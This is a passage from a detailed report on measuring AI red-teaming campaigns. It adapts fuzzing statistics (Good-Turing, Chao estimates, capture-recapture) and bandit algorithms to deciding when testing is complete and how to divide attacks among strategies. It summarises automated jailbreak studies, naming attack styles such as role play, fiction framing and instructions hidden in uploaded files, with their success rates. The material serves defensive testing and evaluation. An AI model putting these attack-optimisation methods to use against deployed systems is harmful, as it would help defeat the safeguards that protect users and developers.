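Each term is the chance that a technique is absent from *n* − 1 successes and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the average chance of discovering a new technique after *n* − 1 successes, which is nearly the same as the chance after *n*.

Only 1% of attempts succeed, so the chance that an attempt reveals a new technique is 12/6,000, or 0.2%. The testers could expect to make about 500 more attempts before finding another.

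Sixty successes are too few for a precise answer. A common approximation for large samples gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 34% around the 20% estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003, which holds for any mixture of techniques. With 60 successes, the guarantee's margin of error is 67 percentage points, so it rules out almost nothing. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take more than 10,000 successes.

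#### The number of techniques that exist

The statistician Anne Chao used the same counts to estimate the total number of species. If testers have found *S* techniques, with f₁ singletons and f₂ doubletons, her estimate is approximately

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the invented campaign this is 22 + 12²/(2 × 4) = 40, which implies that at least 18 techniques remain undiscovered.

Chao presented the formula as a lower bound. It is accurate if all the techniques are equally easy to find, and on average too low if they aren't. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that the problem arises because the probability left for unseen species can be divided among any number of them. The missing 20% in the invented campaign could consist of 18 techniques that each account for about 1.1% of successes, or 2,000 that each account for 0.01%. A sample of 60 can't reliably distinguish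 these cases, even though a developer might be able to fix 18 weaknesses one by one but would need a different strategy for 2,000.

The estimate is also unstable when there are few doubletons. If one more success had repeated a singleton, there would be 11 singletons and 5 doubletons, and the estimated total would fall from 40 to 34. A standard 95% interval for the estimate of 40 runs from about 27 to 93.

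An organiser could therefore describe the same campaign as having covered 80% of successes or, at best, 55% of techniques. The known techniques are the ones that testers use most, so the 80% figure is more relevant to how often a similar attacker would surprise the developer. Neither figure accounts for severity, and the most harmful technique may be among those not yet found.

#### The estimates in a fuzzing campaign

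In his main example, Böhme applies these calculations to much more data, which he collected by running a popular fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 |
| Doubletons | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
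| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

The time since the last discovery, a simpler measure, would have been a poor guide to when to stop testing. Estimates based on it sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds, whereas the Good-Turing estimate changed smoothly.

The estimates of the total were less reliable. The figures at 24 hours imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392. The figures at 12 hours imply nearly 6,400, well above the final estimate of 5,408.

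### What counts as one technique

Red teamers have no general agreement on which attacks count as the same technique, whereas biologists largely agree on which insects belong to the same species. One reviewer might treat a fake control panel and a fake debugging menu as two techniques, while another might call both of them simulated interfaces. The table shows how much these decisions matter when the 60 successes stay the same.

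| How reviewers group the successes | Techniques found | Singletons | Doubletons | Chance that the next success is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grouping | 22 | 12 | 4 | 20% | 40 |
| Merge eight singletons into four pairs | 18 | 4 | 8 | 7% | 19 |
| Split a technique with ten successes into ten variants | 31 | 22 | 4 | 37% | 92 |

The search looks almost finished with the merged grouping, but with the split grouping testers seem to have found only a third of what exists. Reviewers should therefore write down a grouping rule before they calculate anything, and two of them should apply it separately to see how far their results differ.

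One sensible rule is to merge failures that the same repair would fix. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to group failures this way. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure that stays valid however often someone checks it. The rule suits developers because it makes the estimated total an estimate of how many repairs they still have to make. However, the total will change if someone invents a repair that fixes several problems at once.

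#### Counting testers instead of successes

Repetition also makes the search look more complete than it is. If one tester uses a favourite trick ten times, the Good-Turing formula counts each use as a separate draw, which increases *n* without adding singletons.

Counting each technique once per tester avoids this. Suppose that, of the 22 techniques in the invented campaign, 15 came from only one tester each, 3 came from two testers each and 4 came from three or more. Each of the 40 testers is then one observation, and the 15 techniques that only one tester found are singletons. The estimated total is now about 22 + 15²/(2 × 3), or 59 after a small correction for the number of testers. One more tester would be expected to add 15/40, or about 0.4, new techniques.

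This version is also more practical, since a company decides how many people to hire, not how many successes to have. It still assumes that testers work separately and have similar chances of finding each technique. Their chances would differ if they specialised, as could happen here if some techniques worked in only one of the eight harm categories.

### Comparing what two teams find

Ecologists also estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Two red teams can use the same method. Suppose that one team finds 15 techniques, another finds 12, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of what the first team had found. If it also found a third of everything that exists, its 12 techniques are a third of the total, which must be 36:

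15 × 12 / 5 = 36

The teams have found 22 techniques between them, so an estimated 14 of a total of 36 remain. The estimate depends heavily on the small number of techniques the teams have in common. With four in common, the estimated total would be 45, and with six it would be 30.

The calculation requires teams that haven't influenced each other, which is one reason to keep them isolated. Suppose that members of the two teams exchange tips and the overlap rises from 5 to 10 techniques. The estimated total falls to 15 × 12 / 10 = 18. The teams have found 17 techniques between them, so only one seems to be missing, even though they have found five fewer than before and the system is no safer.

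Isolating the teams doesn't remove every source of overlap. Both teams will tend to find the easy techniques and miss the hard ones. Suppose a system has 10 easy techniques, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team will find 12.5 techniques, and they will have 6.6 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of about 24 techniques, when the true total is 100. Teams that have read the same published jailbreaks will also overlap more.

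The error can go the other way if the teams have different assignments. If one team tests in English and the other in Spanish, they may find few of the same techniques even though each has found nearly everything in its own language. Organisers who want to use this method should therefore give both teams the same assignment.

### When the search follows its own discoveries

All of these formulas assume that the chance of finding each technique stays the same throughout the campaign. This is true of blackbox fuzzing, in which a program generates every input in the same way, regardless of earlier results. But a greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and creates further inputs by altering the ones it has kept, so each discovery changes what it tries next and makes related discoveries more likely. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

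Böhme's 2018 study used a greybox fuzzer and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate, but one prediction was much too low. Ten minutes into a test, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The fuzzer actually reached 83.3%, because it had found its way into a new part of the program.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining risk in a greybox campaign. If an engineer stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level, the campaign might have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

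The estimates are too low because they average over the whole campaign, including early inputs that were unlikely to find the errors that can be found now. Something similar could happen with human testers. Suppose that 9 of the 12 singletons in the invented campaign came from the last 1,000 attempts, after a tester noticed that the assistant obeyed instructions in uploaded files. The standard estimate of the discovery probability is 12/6,000, or 0.2% per attempt. Using only the last 1,000 attempts gives 9/1,000, or 0.9%, which is a better estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new.

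#### False peaks

Estimates of the total can also be too low for reasons other than adaptive bias. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators, including three versions of Chao's, by comparing the predicted and actual amounts of code that a fuzzer reached. On five very small programs, where they could establish the true total, six of the seven eventually came within about 15% of it on average.

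On real programs, the estimators produced what the researchers call "false peaks", estimated totals that the fuzzer later exceeded. AFL++, a successor to AFL, had reached 15,296 blocks of code in a video-processing program after one day, when the highest of the seven estimates of the total was 17,237. After a week it had reached 22,555. For another program, all seven estimators indicated after three hours that the fuzzer had already reached all 1,095 blocks it could, but it later reached 1,124.

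To remove adaptive bias, the researchers then simulated campaigns in which the chance of reaching each block stayed constant. The estimators still predicted false peaks early on. They became accurate to within about 3% only once the simulated campaign had reached roughly a tenth of the length at which discoveries ran out. A red team that still regularly finds new techniques may be far from that point.

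#### Attempts to correct the estimates

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to predict how quickly a greybox fuzzer will reach new code. The method shuffles the order of the results within short stretches of the campaign, during which the fuzzer's behaviour changes little. Each shuffled stretch resembles a small blackbox campaign, so the standard formulas apply to it. The method then fits a trend to the estimates from many stretches and extends it into the future. On four of five programs, its error was at least ten times smaller than that of an established method. Longer stretches contain more data but also more adaptive bias.

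Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025) addresses the opposite error, overestimation. A single input can reach hundreds of pieces of code that always occur together, and the usual formula counts each as a separate singleton. In their example, the 100th input enters a new part of a program and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They build on a formula by Ma and Chao that instead counts the inputs containing at least one singleton. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%.

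The same correction could matter for human testers, because one who gets past a filter may find several related techniques within an hour. In the invented campaign, 15 techniques were each found by only one tester. If those 15 came from just six people, the chance that another tester would find anything new is about 6/40, or 15%. The average of 0.4 new techniques per tester is still correct, but many testers would find nothing and a few would find several.

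Across eight programs, Lee and Böhme's method cut the typical error to about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's in blackbox fuzzing. Greybox fuzzing remained difficult. One estimator from the 2021 study was on average about 2,600 times too low, and another was about 70 times too high. The new method was still about 33 times too high on average. Overestimates waste testing time, and underestimates may lead someone to release an unsafe program.

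Other researchers hope that adaptive bias fades late in a campaign and that a simple signal shows when it has. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test one candidate signal, the point at which singletons and doubletons become equally common, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will compare greybox with blackbox fuzzing and use artificial programs whose true totals they know. They acknowledge that the bias could level off or grow again. Even if the signal proves reliable, the invented campaign, with 12 singletons and 4 doubletons, is far from reaching it.

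### From fuzzers to human testers

These studies all used programs as testers, so it is unknown how accurate the estimates or their corrections would be for a human red team. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Likewise, an estimate of 40 techniques from a human red team covers only what similar people could find with the same tools, time and instructions. It doesn't include attacks that only a chemist or a Zulu speaker would think of, unless the campaign had such people.

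A fuzzer records the path each input takes through the program, including harmless inputs, so it can estimate the chance of reaching new code even if it has never caused a crash. That chance is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. In a human red-team campaign, a refusal provides no comparable record. For the harm category with no successes in 750 attempts, the Good-Turing formula gives zero divided by zero, and the organiser has to rely on the upper bounds for null results. Organisers could log intermediate events, such as partial answers or the tools an agent used, but they would need evidence that new events of this kind tend to precede new weaknesses.

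People also adapt in more ways than fuzzers do. Testers can make the estimates too low by building on a discovery, as in greybox fuzzing, or too high by getting tired. When both happen in the same campaign, an organiser can't tell from theory alone whether the estimates are too high or too low.

The correction that Lee and Böhme adapted for greybox fuzzing makes a separate estimate for each saved input that the fuzzer alters. To try something similar with people, the organiser would need better logs, which record the earlier attack that each new one grew out of.

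Organisers can also check the estimates against their own results. If f₀ is the estimated number of undiscovered techniques, a formula that Böhme takes from ecology predicts that the next *m* successes will reveal

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

new ones. For the invented campaign, with f₀ = 18, f₁ = 12 and n = 60, another 60 successes should reveal about nine new techniques. The company could test this by running the campaign again with similar people, or it could make a prediction from the first 3,000 attempts and compare it with what testers found in the other 3,000. The organisers of a competition with thousands of successes, such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, could repeat the check at many points and for each model separately. If the predictions were consistently too low, they would have a measure of how much learning and sharing had distorted the estimates.

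## How should effort be divided when the chance of success changes?

Organisers have to decide how many attempts to devote to attacks that already work and how many to those that testers have barely tried. Statisticians study this choice as a multi-armed bandit, a model of dividing repeated tries among options whose rewards are unknown. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who can learn which machine pays best only by playing them. In a red-team campaign, the options might be attack strategies or categories of harm, and the reward is usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

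Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration, and using the option that has done best so far is called exploitation. A tester who explores too little may settle on a mediocre strategy, while one who explores too much wastes attempts on strategies that don't work. The usual measure of this waste is regret. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, define it for *T* tries as

regret = T × μ* − expected total reward

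where μ* is the average reward of the best option. If the best strategy succeeds 5% of the time and a tester makes 100 attempts with one that succeeds 3% of the time, those attempts add two successes to the regret.

### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, uses the option with the best record most of the time and picks one at random on a small share of tries. Two other rules explore more selectively.

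An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each option a score and picks the highest. For option *i*, the score is

observed success rate + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

where *n* is the total number of tries so far, nᵢ is the number of tries with that option, and *c* controls how much the rule explores. The second term is a bonus for options with few tries. Suppose that a tester has succeeded in 3 of 60 role-play attacks and in none of 20 attacks that hide an instruction in a file. With a *c* of 2, role play scores 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59 and the hidden instruction scores 0 + 0.94 = 0.94, so the tester should hide an instruction next. With a *c* of 0.1, the scores are 0.08 and 0.05, and the tester should use role play.

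The choice of *c* matters a lot when successes are rare, because a large bonus outweighs the difference between success rates. If role play works 5% of the time and hidden instructions never work, a UCB rule with a *c* of 2 would still use hidden instructions in nearly 30% of the first 6,000 attempts.

Thompson sampling relies on random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the distribution after *s* successes and *f* failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). In the example, this gives Beta(4, 58) for role play and Beta(1, 21) for hidden instructions. The draw for hidden instructions is higher about 30% of the time, so the tester would try them about that often until more results came in.

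In their standard forms, both rules assume that each option has a fixed average reward. The UCB score gives a success from the first day the same weight as one from this morning, and an option's bonus shrinks with every try, however old. Thompson sampling likewise combines all of an option's successes and failures into one distribution, regardless of their age.

### What changes the reward

| Cause | What happens to the chance of success | What the organiser can do |
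|---|---|---|
| Testers improve | It usually rises gradually | Compare testers at the same stage of practice |
| New findings run out | It falls for new findings, though old attacks may still work | Count new findings separately from successes |
| The developer patches a weakness | It drops suddenly for some attacks | Start a new count for each version |
| The company replaces the model | It can move either way | Start a new count and replay some old attacks |
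| The organiser changes the judge | It appears to move although the system hasn't changed | Have the new judge score a sample of old conversations |

Several of these changes can happen in the same week. If testers improve by as much as a patch sets them back, the success rate will stay level even though both the testers and the system have changed.

### A strategy that stops working

Suppose strategy A succeeds in 8 of its first 100 attempts. The developer then patches the weakness, and the next 100 attempts all fail. Strategy B has succeeded steadily in 3% of attempts, or 6 out of 200.

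A's pooled success rate is 8 out of 200, or 4%, so a rule that uses the whole record still ranks it above B. UCB gives both strategies the same bonus because both have been tried equally often, so it picks A. Thompson sampling picks A about 70% of the time. A tester who always followed the pooled rates would make 67 more useless attempts with A before its rate fell below 3%.

A tester takes longer to give up a strategy that has worked well for a long time. If A had succeeded in 80 of 1,000 attempts before the patch, it would take 1,667 straight failures afterward for its pooled rate to fall below 3%.

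A sliding window solves this by discarding old results. In the last 100 tries with each strategy, A succeeded 0 times and B succeeded 3 times. Thompson sampling based only on these results would pick A about 6% of the time, often enough to notice if the patch later failed.

The length of the window is hard to choose. A short window reflects changes quickly but may make a working strategy look useless, as the table shows.

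| Tries in the window | Chance that a steady 3% strategy shows no success | Failures before a patched 8% strategy typically looks worse than 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | About 13 |
| 100 | 5% | About 63 |
| 500 | Less than 0.001% | About 310 |

If the organiser knows when the patch went in, the tester can discard A's results from before that date and keep all of B's, provided the patch didn't affect B. Windows are more useful for unannounced changes or gradual ones, such as learning.

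### Guarantees when rewards change

Regret is harder to define once the best option can change. Suppose A works 8% of the time for 1,000 attempts and then never works again, while B works 3% of the time throughout. Over 2,000 attempts, a tester who used only A would expect 80 successes, and one who used only B would expect 60. A tester who switched from A to B after 1,000 attempts would expect 110. Compared with the best single option, the tester who keeps using A has no regret, despite wasting the last 1,000 attempts.

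Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) compared a tester with someone who always knows which option is best at that moment. Nobody can do well by this standard if rewards change without limit, so they set a limit, *V*, on the total change. They measured the total by taking the largest change in any option's average reward between each try and the next, and adding these up over the campaign. A patch that cuts a success rate from 8% to zero adds 0.08 to the total, and so does practice that slowly raises a rate from 1% to 9%.

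Their method divides the campaign into blocks and forgets everything at the start of each one. The blocks are shorter when *V* is larger. With *K* options and *T* tries, the regret grows roughly in proportion to

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

No method can do better in general, except by constant or logarithmic factors. The average regret per try shrinks as a campaign gets longer if *V* stays the same. But the guarantee isn't much use when successes are rare. If *K* × *V* is 1, the expression comes to about 330 for 6,000 tries, but the testers in the invented campaign had only 60 successes.

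Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire (2002) made no assumption about how rewards change. In their adversarial bandit, an opponent may choose the rewards. Their method, Exp3, gives each option a weight and picks options at random, favoring those with larger weights. After a success, it divides the reward by the chance it had given that option and increases the option's weight accordingly. The division compensates for some options being picked less often. A small amount of random exploration ensures that every option keeps some chance of being picked.

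Exp3's guarantee compares its total with that of the best single option. If the best option would earn at most *g* successes, and the user sets the amount of exploration to suit *g*, the expected shortfall is at most

2.63 × √(g × K × ln K)

For the 2,000 attempts with A and B, *g* is about 80 and the bound is about 28, so the expected number of successes with Exp3 is at least 52. With eight options and the same *g*, the bound is about 96, which is larger than *g*, so the guarantee would hold even if Exp3 produced no successes. Exp3 may do much better than this, because the guarantee covers the worst possible pattern of rewards.

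#### When the defender reacts

An adversarial bandit's guarantee is less informative when the developer responds to attacks, because it compares the tester's choices with what another option would have earned if the rewards had stayed the same. A developer who watches the testers would have responded differently to different choices, which would have changed the rewards.

Suppose a filter can block only one strategy at a time, and every Monday the developer sets it to block whichever strategy testers used most in the previous week. Testers who always use A succeed in the first week and then fail. Always using B would have done no better, because the developer would have blocked B from the second week. But B was never blocked in the weeks on record, so the testers appear to have lost a great deal by not using it. The best plan is to switch every week, but the guarantee applies only to comparisons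 with testers who never switch.

Real patches are usually more permanent. Each success gives the developer information that can help fix the weakness, so using a strategy now may make it less useful later. An attacker might save a good strategy for a valuable target. In a campaign, the organiser can avoid much of this problem by asking the developer to delay non-urgent repairs until the end of a testing phase.

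### Rewarding new findings

If an organiser rewards only new findings to discourage repetition, each option's average reward falls as testers use it, even if neither the system nor the testers change. An option with ten easy findings yields no further reward once testers have found all ten, although the attacks may all still work.

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013) studied this problem for engineers searching for dangerous faults in an electricity network. Their rule, Good-UCB, replaces the observed success rate in UCB with the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next try reveals something new. Option *i* has a score of

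f₁ᵢ / nᵢ + C × √(ln(4t) / nᵢ)

where f₁ᵢ is the number of findings that the option has produced exactly once, *t* is the number of the current try, and *C* controls exploration.

Suppose that testers have made 300 role-play attempts and succeeded 30 times, using each of two techniques repeatedly. They have also made 300 attempts with hidden instructions and succeeded six times, using four techniques once each and a fifth twice. Under ordinary UCB, the next attempt would go to role play, because its success rate is 10% against 2%. Under Good-UCB, it would go to hidden instructions, because the estimated chance of a new finding there is 4/300, or 1.3%, against zero for role play.

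For a company that wants to repair as many weaknesses as possible, Good-UCB's choice is clearly better. But the rule assumes that each option produces findings independently with fixed probabilities, and the main analysis also assumes that no two options can produce the same finding. These assumptions may not hold in red-teaming, because human testers learn and one technique may work in several harm categories. An organiser could still use the idea informally by asking each week which areas have recently produced previously unseen techniques.

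### Bandits in automated red teaming

Several recent studies have used bandit algorithms to direct attacks on language models. They all tested automated attackers, not human teams, so the attackers could switch strategy instantly and make thousands of attempts without fatigue.

#### RedTWIZ

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system entered by its authors in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition between automated attackers and models defended by other teams. The defending teams had modified the same base system in different ways. An attacking team could probe each defender before a tournament stage in which successful attacks counted towards its score.

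To choose a rule, the researchers ran simulations with seven attack strategies. Each simulation began with 200 conversations divided equally among the strategies, followed by 200 in which the rule being tested determined the strategy. The table shows the success rates in the second stage.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 78% | 29% | 80% |
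| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Learning from results made a big difference against Claude. The gains on the other two models were small enough that chance could explain much of them. On Llama, even the least successful strategy worked in 55% of conversations when all seven strategies were used equally often, so there was less to gain from choosing well.

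The team chose UCB for the tournament, although Thompson sampling had done better against Claude, because UCB spread its attempts more evenly. Against Llama, epsilon-greedy used one strategy in 147 of 200 conversations, and Thompson sampling never used two of the seven strategies. UCB used its most common strategy in only 57 conversations. Horal and colleagues worried that a rule concentrating on a few strategies would leave much of the range of attacks untested.

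UCB did less well at choosing among ten kinds of malicious request, such as worms and phishing. It gave each between 8.7% and 11.6% of the conversations, nearly an equal split. The researchers used epsilon-greedy for this choice instead.

In the second tournament, UCB directed 200 conversations at each of five defenders, with success rates from 15.5% to 66%. But against three of them, the strategy it used most wasn't the most successful. Against one defender, it used a strategy with a 25% success rate in 111 conversations and one with a 44% success rate in only 69. This could be because results changed after the probing stage. The judges may also have disagreed, since the system learned from its own judges while the published success rates follow Amazon's guidelines. A bandit can only maximise the reward it receives, so a poor judge will lead it to favour the wrong strategies.

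The team's final success rate rose from 28% in the first tournament to 35% in the second, then fell to 12% in the third. The system had four strategies and no bandit in the first tournament, and seven strategies and a bandit in the second. In the third, it also had a bandit for choosing the type of request. Horal and colleagues attribute the fall partly to stronger defenders. The three results don't show how much the bandit helped, because the strategies and defenders changed at the same time.

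#### Red-Bandit

*Red-Bandit* treats ten attack styles, such as slang and role play, as the options. Ziakas and colleagues trained a separate add-on to make an attacking model write in each style, then used UCB or epsilon-greedy to choose among the add-ons.

Exploration lowered the success rate when the system had only one try at each request. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 30% of harmful requests with one try, compared with 48% for Atoxia, an earlier method without a bandit. With ten tries, the UCB version succeeded at least once on 93% of requests, compared with 82% for Atoxia. A reply counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

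In a test against Llama 3.1 8B, choosing styles with a bandit instead of at random raised the one-try success rate from 38.5% to 50.9% when the attacking model had no special training, and from 55.8% to 58.7% when it had the trained add-ons. The test set contained about 104 requests, so the second gain amounts to three requests and could easily be luck.

Organisers should be cautious about inferring a model's particular weaknesses from the styles a bandit uses most. Ziakas and colleagues suggest that these styles reveal such weaknesses, but their two bandit rules, epsilon-greedy and UCB, disagreed about the most-used style on three of the four models reported. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its attacks, while UCB used them in 10% and favoured historical scenarios. An early lucky success can lead epsilon-greedy to use one style repeatedly, so organisers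 should retest any apparent weakness with equal numbers of attempts in each style.

#### Adaptive instruction composition

A larger experiment shows how a bandit can produce many more successes without finding a wider range of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. These form more than 670 million pairs of one request and one tactic, far too many to try individually. Its version of Thompson sampling used a small neural network to predict, from the meaning of their texts, which pairs would work, so a success with one pair also raised the scores of similar pairs.

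In each of 10,000 trials, the program drew 500 combinations at random and picked the one with the highest score. A language model then used that combination to write an attack. The researchers compared random selection with two versions of the bandit, one set to explore more and the other to exploit more. The table gives their results against Llama 3 70B.

| | Random selection | More exploration | More exploitation |
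|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |

The version that exploited more had 4,500 successes, almost three times the 1,552 of the version that explored more, but they covered 20% fewer different requests. The program did not reuse a combination of request and tactic once it had worked, but it could still pair the same request with another tactic, and evidently did so often. A company looking for examples of a known weakness might want the larger set of successes, while one looking for gaps in its safety training would probably learn more from the smaller set.

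Zymet and colleagues also plotted a running success rate over the previous 200 trials. A human campaign could use the same plot, but if the true rate were 1%, a window of 200 attempts would contain only two successes on average.

#### CART

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rule to limit repetition. In this system, one model writes a test, the target responds, and a third model judges the result. CART first tests each of 12 risk categories, then uses Thompson sampling to choose a category based on all the failures it has found in each so far. It also returns regularly to known test cases. Whichever category it chooses, the model that writes the test must vary features such as the language, role or setting, so the system can return to a weak area without asking nearly the same question.

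The researchers gave the testing system 1,000 rounds for most experiments and 3,200 for tests of agents. They report that it found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts on every target where they compared the two. They warn that its failure rates don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use, because it is designed to concentrate on weak areas.

Looking at each category separately removes only part of this distortion, because a bandit stops trying options that start badly. Suppose an option works half the time, and a tester abandons it if the first try fails and tries once more if it succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. This is below the true 50% because an option that fails on the first try is never tested again, so its low rate is never corrected.

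#### Success rises as attacks become more alike

Tava's experiment, which trained one language model to attack another, shows how far a reward for success alone can narrow a search. The attacker could write anything, so it wasn't choosing from a fixed set of options as a bandit does. Diversity here means how much the attacks written for the same harmful request differed in meaning. By the final checks, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity.

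Over the same period, the attacker became far more successful. At the start, its first attack worked on 4% of the test requests in one run and on none in the other two. After the last update, it worked on 73%, 58% and 81%. Requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

Diversity fell overall, but in two runs it first rose well above its starting level during the early updates, so a shorter experiment might have suggested that training made attacks more varied. The attacks also became longer, which by itself tends to make them look more alike. Among attacks of similar length, about 70% of the diversity remained. Tava did no comparison run with a different reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from rewarding only success.

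### The Arena's nearly straight line

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, human testers switched freely among models and scenarios, with no bandit rule assigning their attacks. The organisers plotted each model's total successes against its total attempts, and the lines were nearly straight. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concludes that the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant, and that even the more robust models remained vulnerable under sustained attack.

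The lines are good evidence that participants hadn't run out of ways to succeed by the end. They don't show that each participant's chance of success was constant, because the overall rate can stay steady even when skill and the choice of targets change a lot. In the invented example below, testers become twice as good at both easy and hard scenarios, but they also switch from mostly easy scenarios to mostly hard ones.

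| | Share of attempts on easy scenarios | Success rate on easy scenarios | Success rate on hard scenarios | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 3.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Second half | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3% |

Such a move would make sense if people had already collected the prizes for the easy scenarios. Something similar can happen when beginners replace skilled participants, or when someone who has broken an easier model uses the same attack on a harder one.

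The number of successes can also keep rising in a straight line when testers are discovering fewer new techniques, if they reuse the old ones more often. In that case, a plot of distinct techniques would flatten as new discoveries slowed.

The Arena's lines bend in places. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B became steeper between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. The organisers link sharp bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates that worked on many models. SecAlign's line also went flat because the model was temporarily unavailable. Without a record of the outage, an analyst might have thought participants had run out of ideas.

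Smaller changes are hard to see in a running total. If Gemini's success rate had halved for 1,000 of its roughly 19,600 attempts, the line would have ended only about 2.5% lower. Plotting each scenario's success rate over recent attempts would show such changes more clearly.

### Dividing effort among human testers

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that a bandit could choose among human red teamers as well as automated methods, but they didn't test this. Unlike slot machines, people are affected by how often they are picked. A tester whom the rule passes over gets less practice and may never show what they can do, while one it picks constantly may get tired. Testers also need time to get used to a new kind of attack when they switch.

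A weekly plan would suit people better than a rule that changes their task after every attempt. Suppose the invented campaign lasts four weeks, with 1,500 attempts a week. The organiser could reserve 60 attempts a week for each of the eight harm categories, 480 in total, and assign the other 1,020 to areas that have recently produced new findings. Sixty attempts would probably reveal a weakness that each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing, so a category that looked safe in the first week would be retested reasonably well after each change to the system.

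The 480 reserved attempts would also give a success rate that doesn't depend on where testers found weaknesses earlier. At a true rate of 1%, though, they would produce only about five successes a week, so the organiser could detect large changes but not small ones.

To find out why the rate changed, the organiser could save a varied set of attacks from the first week, including some that worked only occasionally, and replay each one many times every week with the same judge. If the saved attacks succeed as often as before but the testers' success rate rises, the testers have probably improved or found something new. If the saved attacks suddenly stop working, the developer has probably changed the system, and the organiser should start a new count.

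## Do the results hold against attackers who adapt to the defence?

A campaign's results show how the testers' attacks fared, but a developer wants to know what will happen once anyone can attack the system. Later attackers will differ from the testers in several ways, some of which cause the campaign to understate the risk and some to overstate it.

| | Testers in a campaign | Attackers after release |
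|---|---|---|
| Number | Usually dozens or hundreds | Possibly many thousands |
| Skill | Often experts, hired or attracted by prizes | Probably mostly novices, with some experts |
| Time | Days or weeks | As long as the system is available |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the organiser tells them | What the developer publishes and other attackers work out |
| Published attacks | Those that exist at the time | Those, plus any that people publish later |
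| Penalties | Usually none | Sometimes a ban or a report to the police |

An adaptive attacker chooses the next attack based on earlier responses or the defence in place. Human testers do this too, but only until the campaign ends.

### Why a confidence interval doesn't cover the difference

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for kinds of attacker who never took part.

Suppose that specialists make 5% of the attempts on the invented campaign's assistant after release, and that the campaign included no specialists. Everyone else succeeds 1% of the time, as the testers did. If specialists succeed with probability *s*, the overall success rate is

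0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × *s*

The campaign provides no information about *s*, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Hiring twice as many testers of the same kind would narrow the interval around 1% but not this range.

To apply the campaign's results to later attackers, the analyst needs a further assumption. The analyst could assume that the testers were at least as capable as any later attacker, in which case the campaign's upper bound on the success rate also applies to later attackers. Or the analyst could assume that the campaign included every important kind of attacker, and weight the results for each kind by its expected share of later attempts. The success counts can't support either assumption, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the testers' records on other systems or data on who misuses similar products.

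### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations measured how much difference adaptation can make by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing them against a fixed set of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

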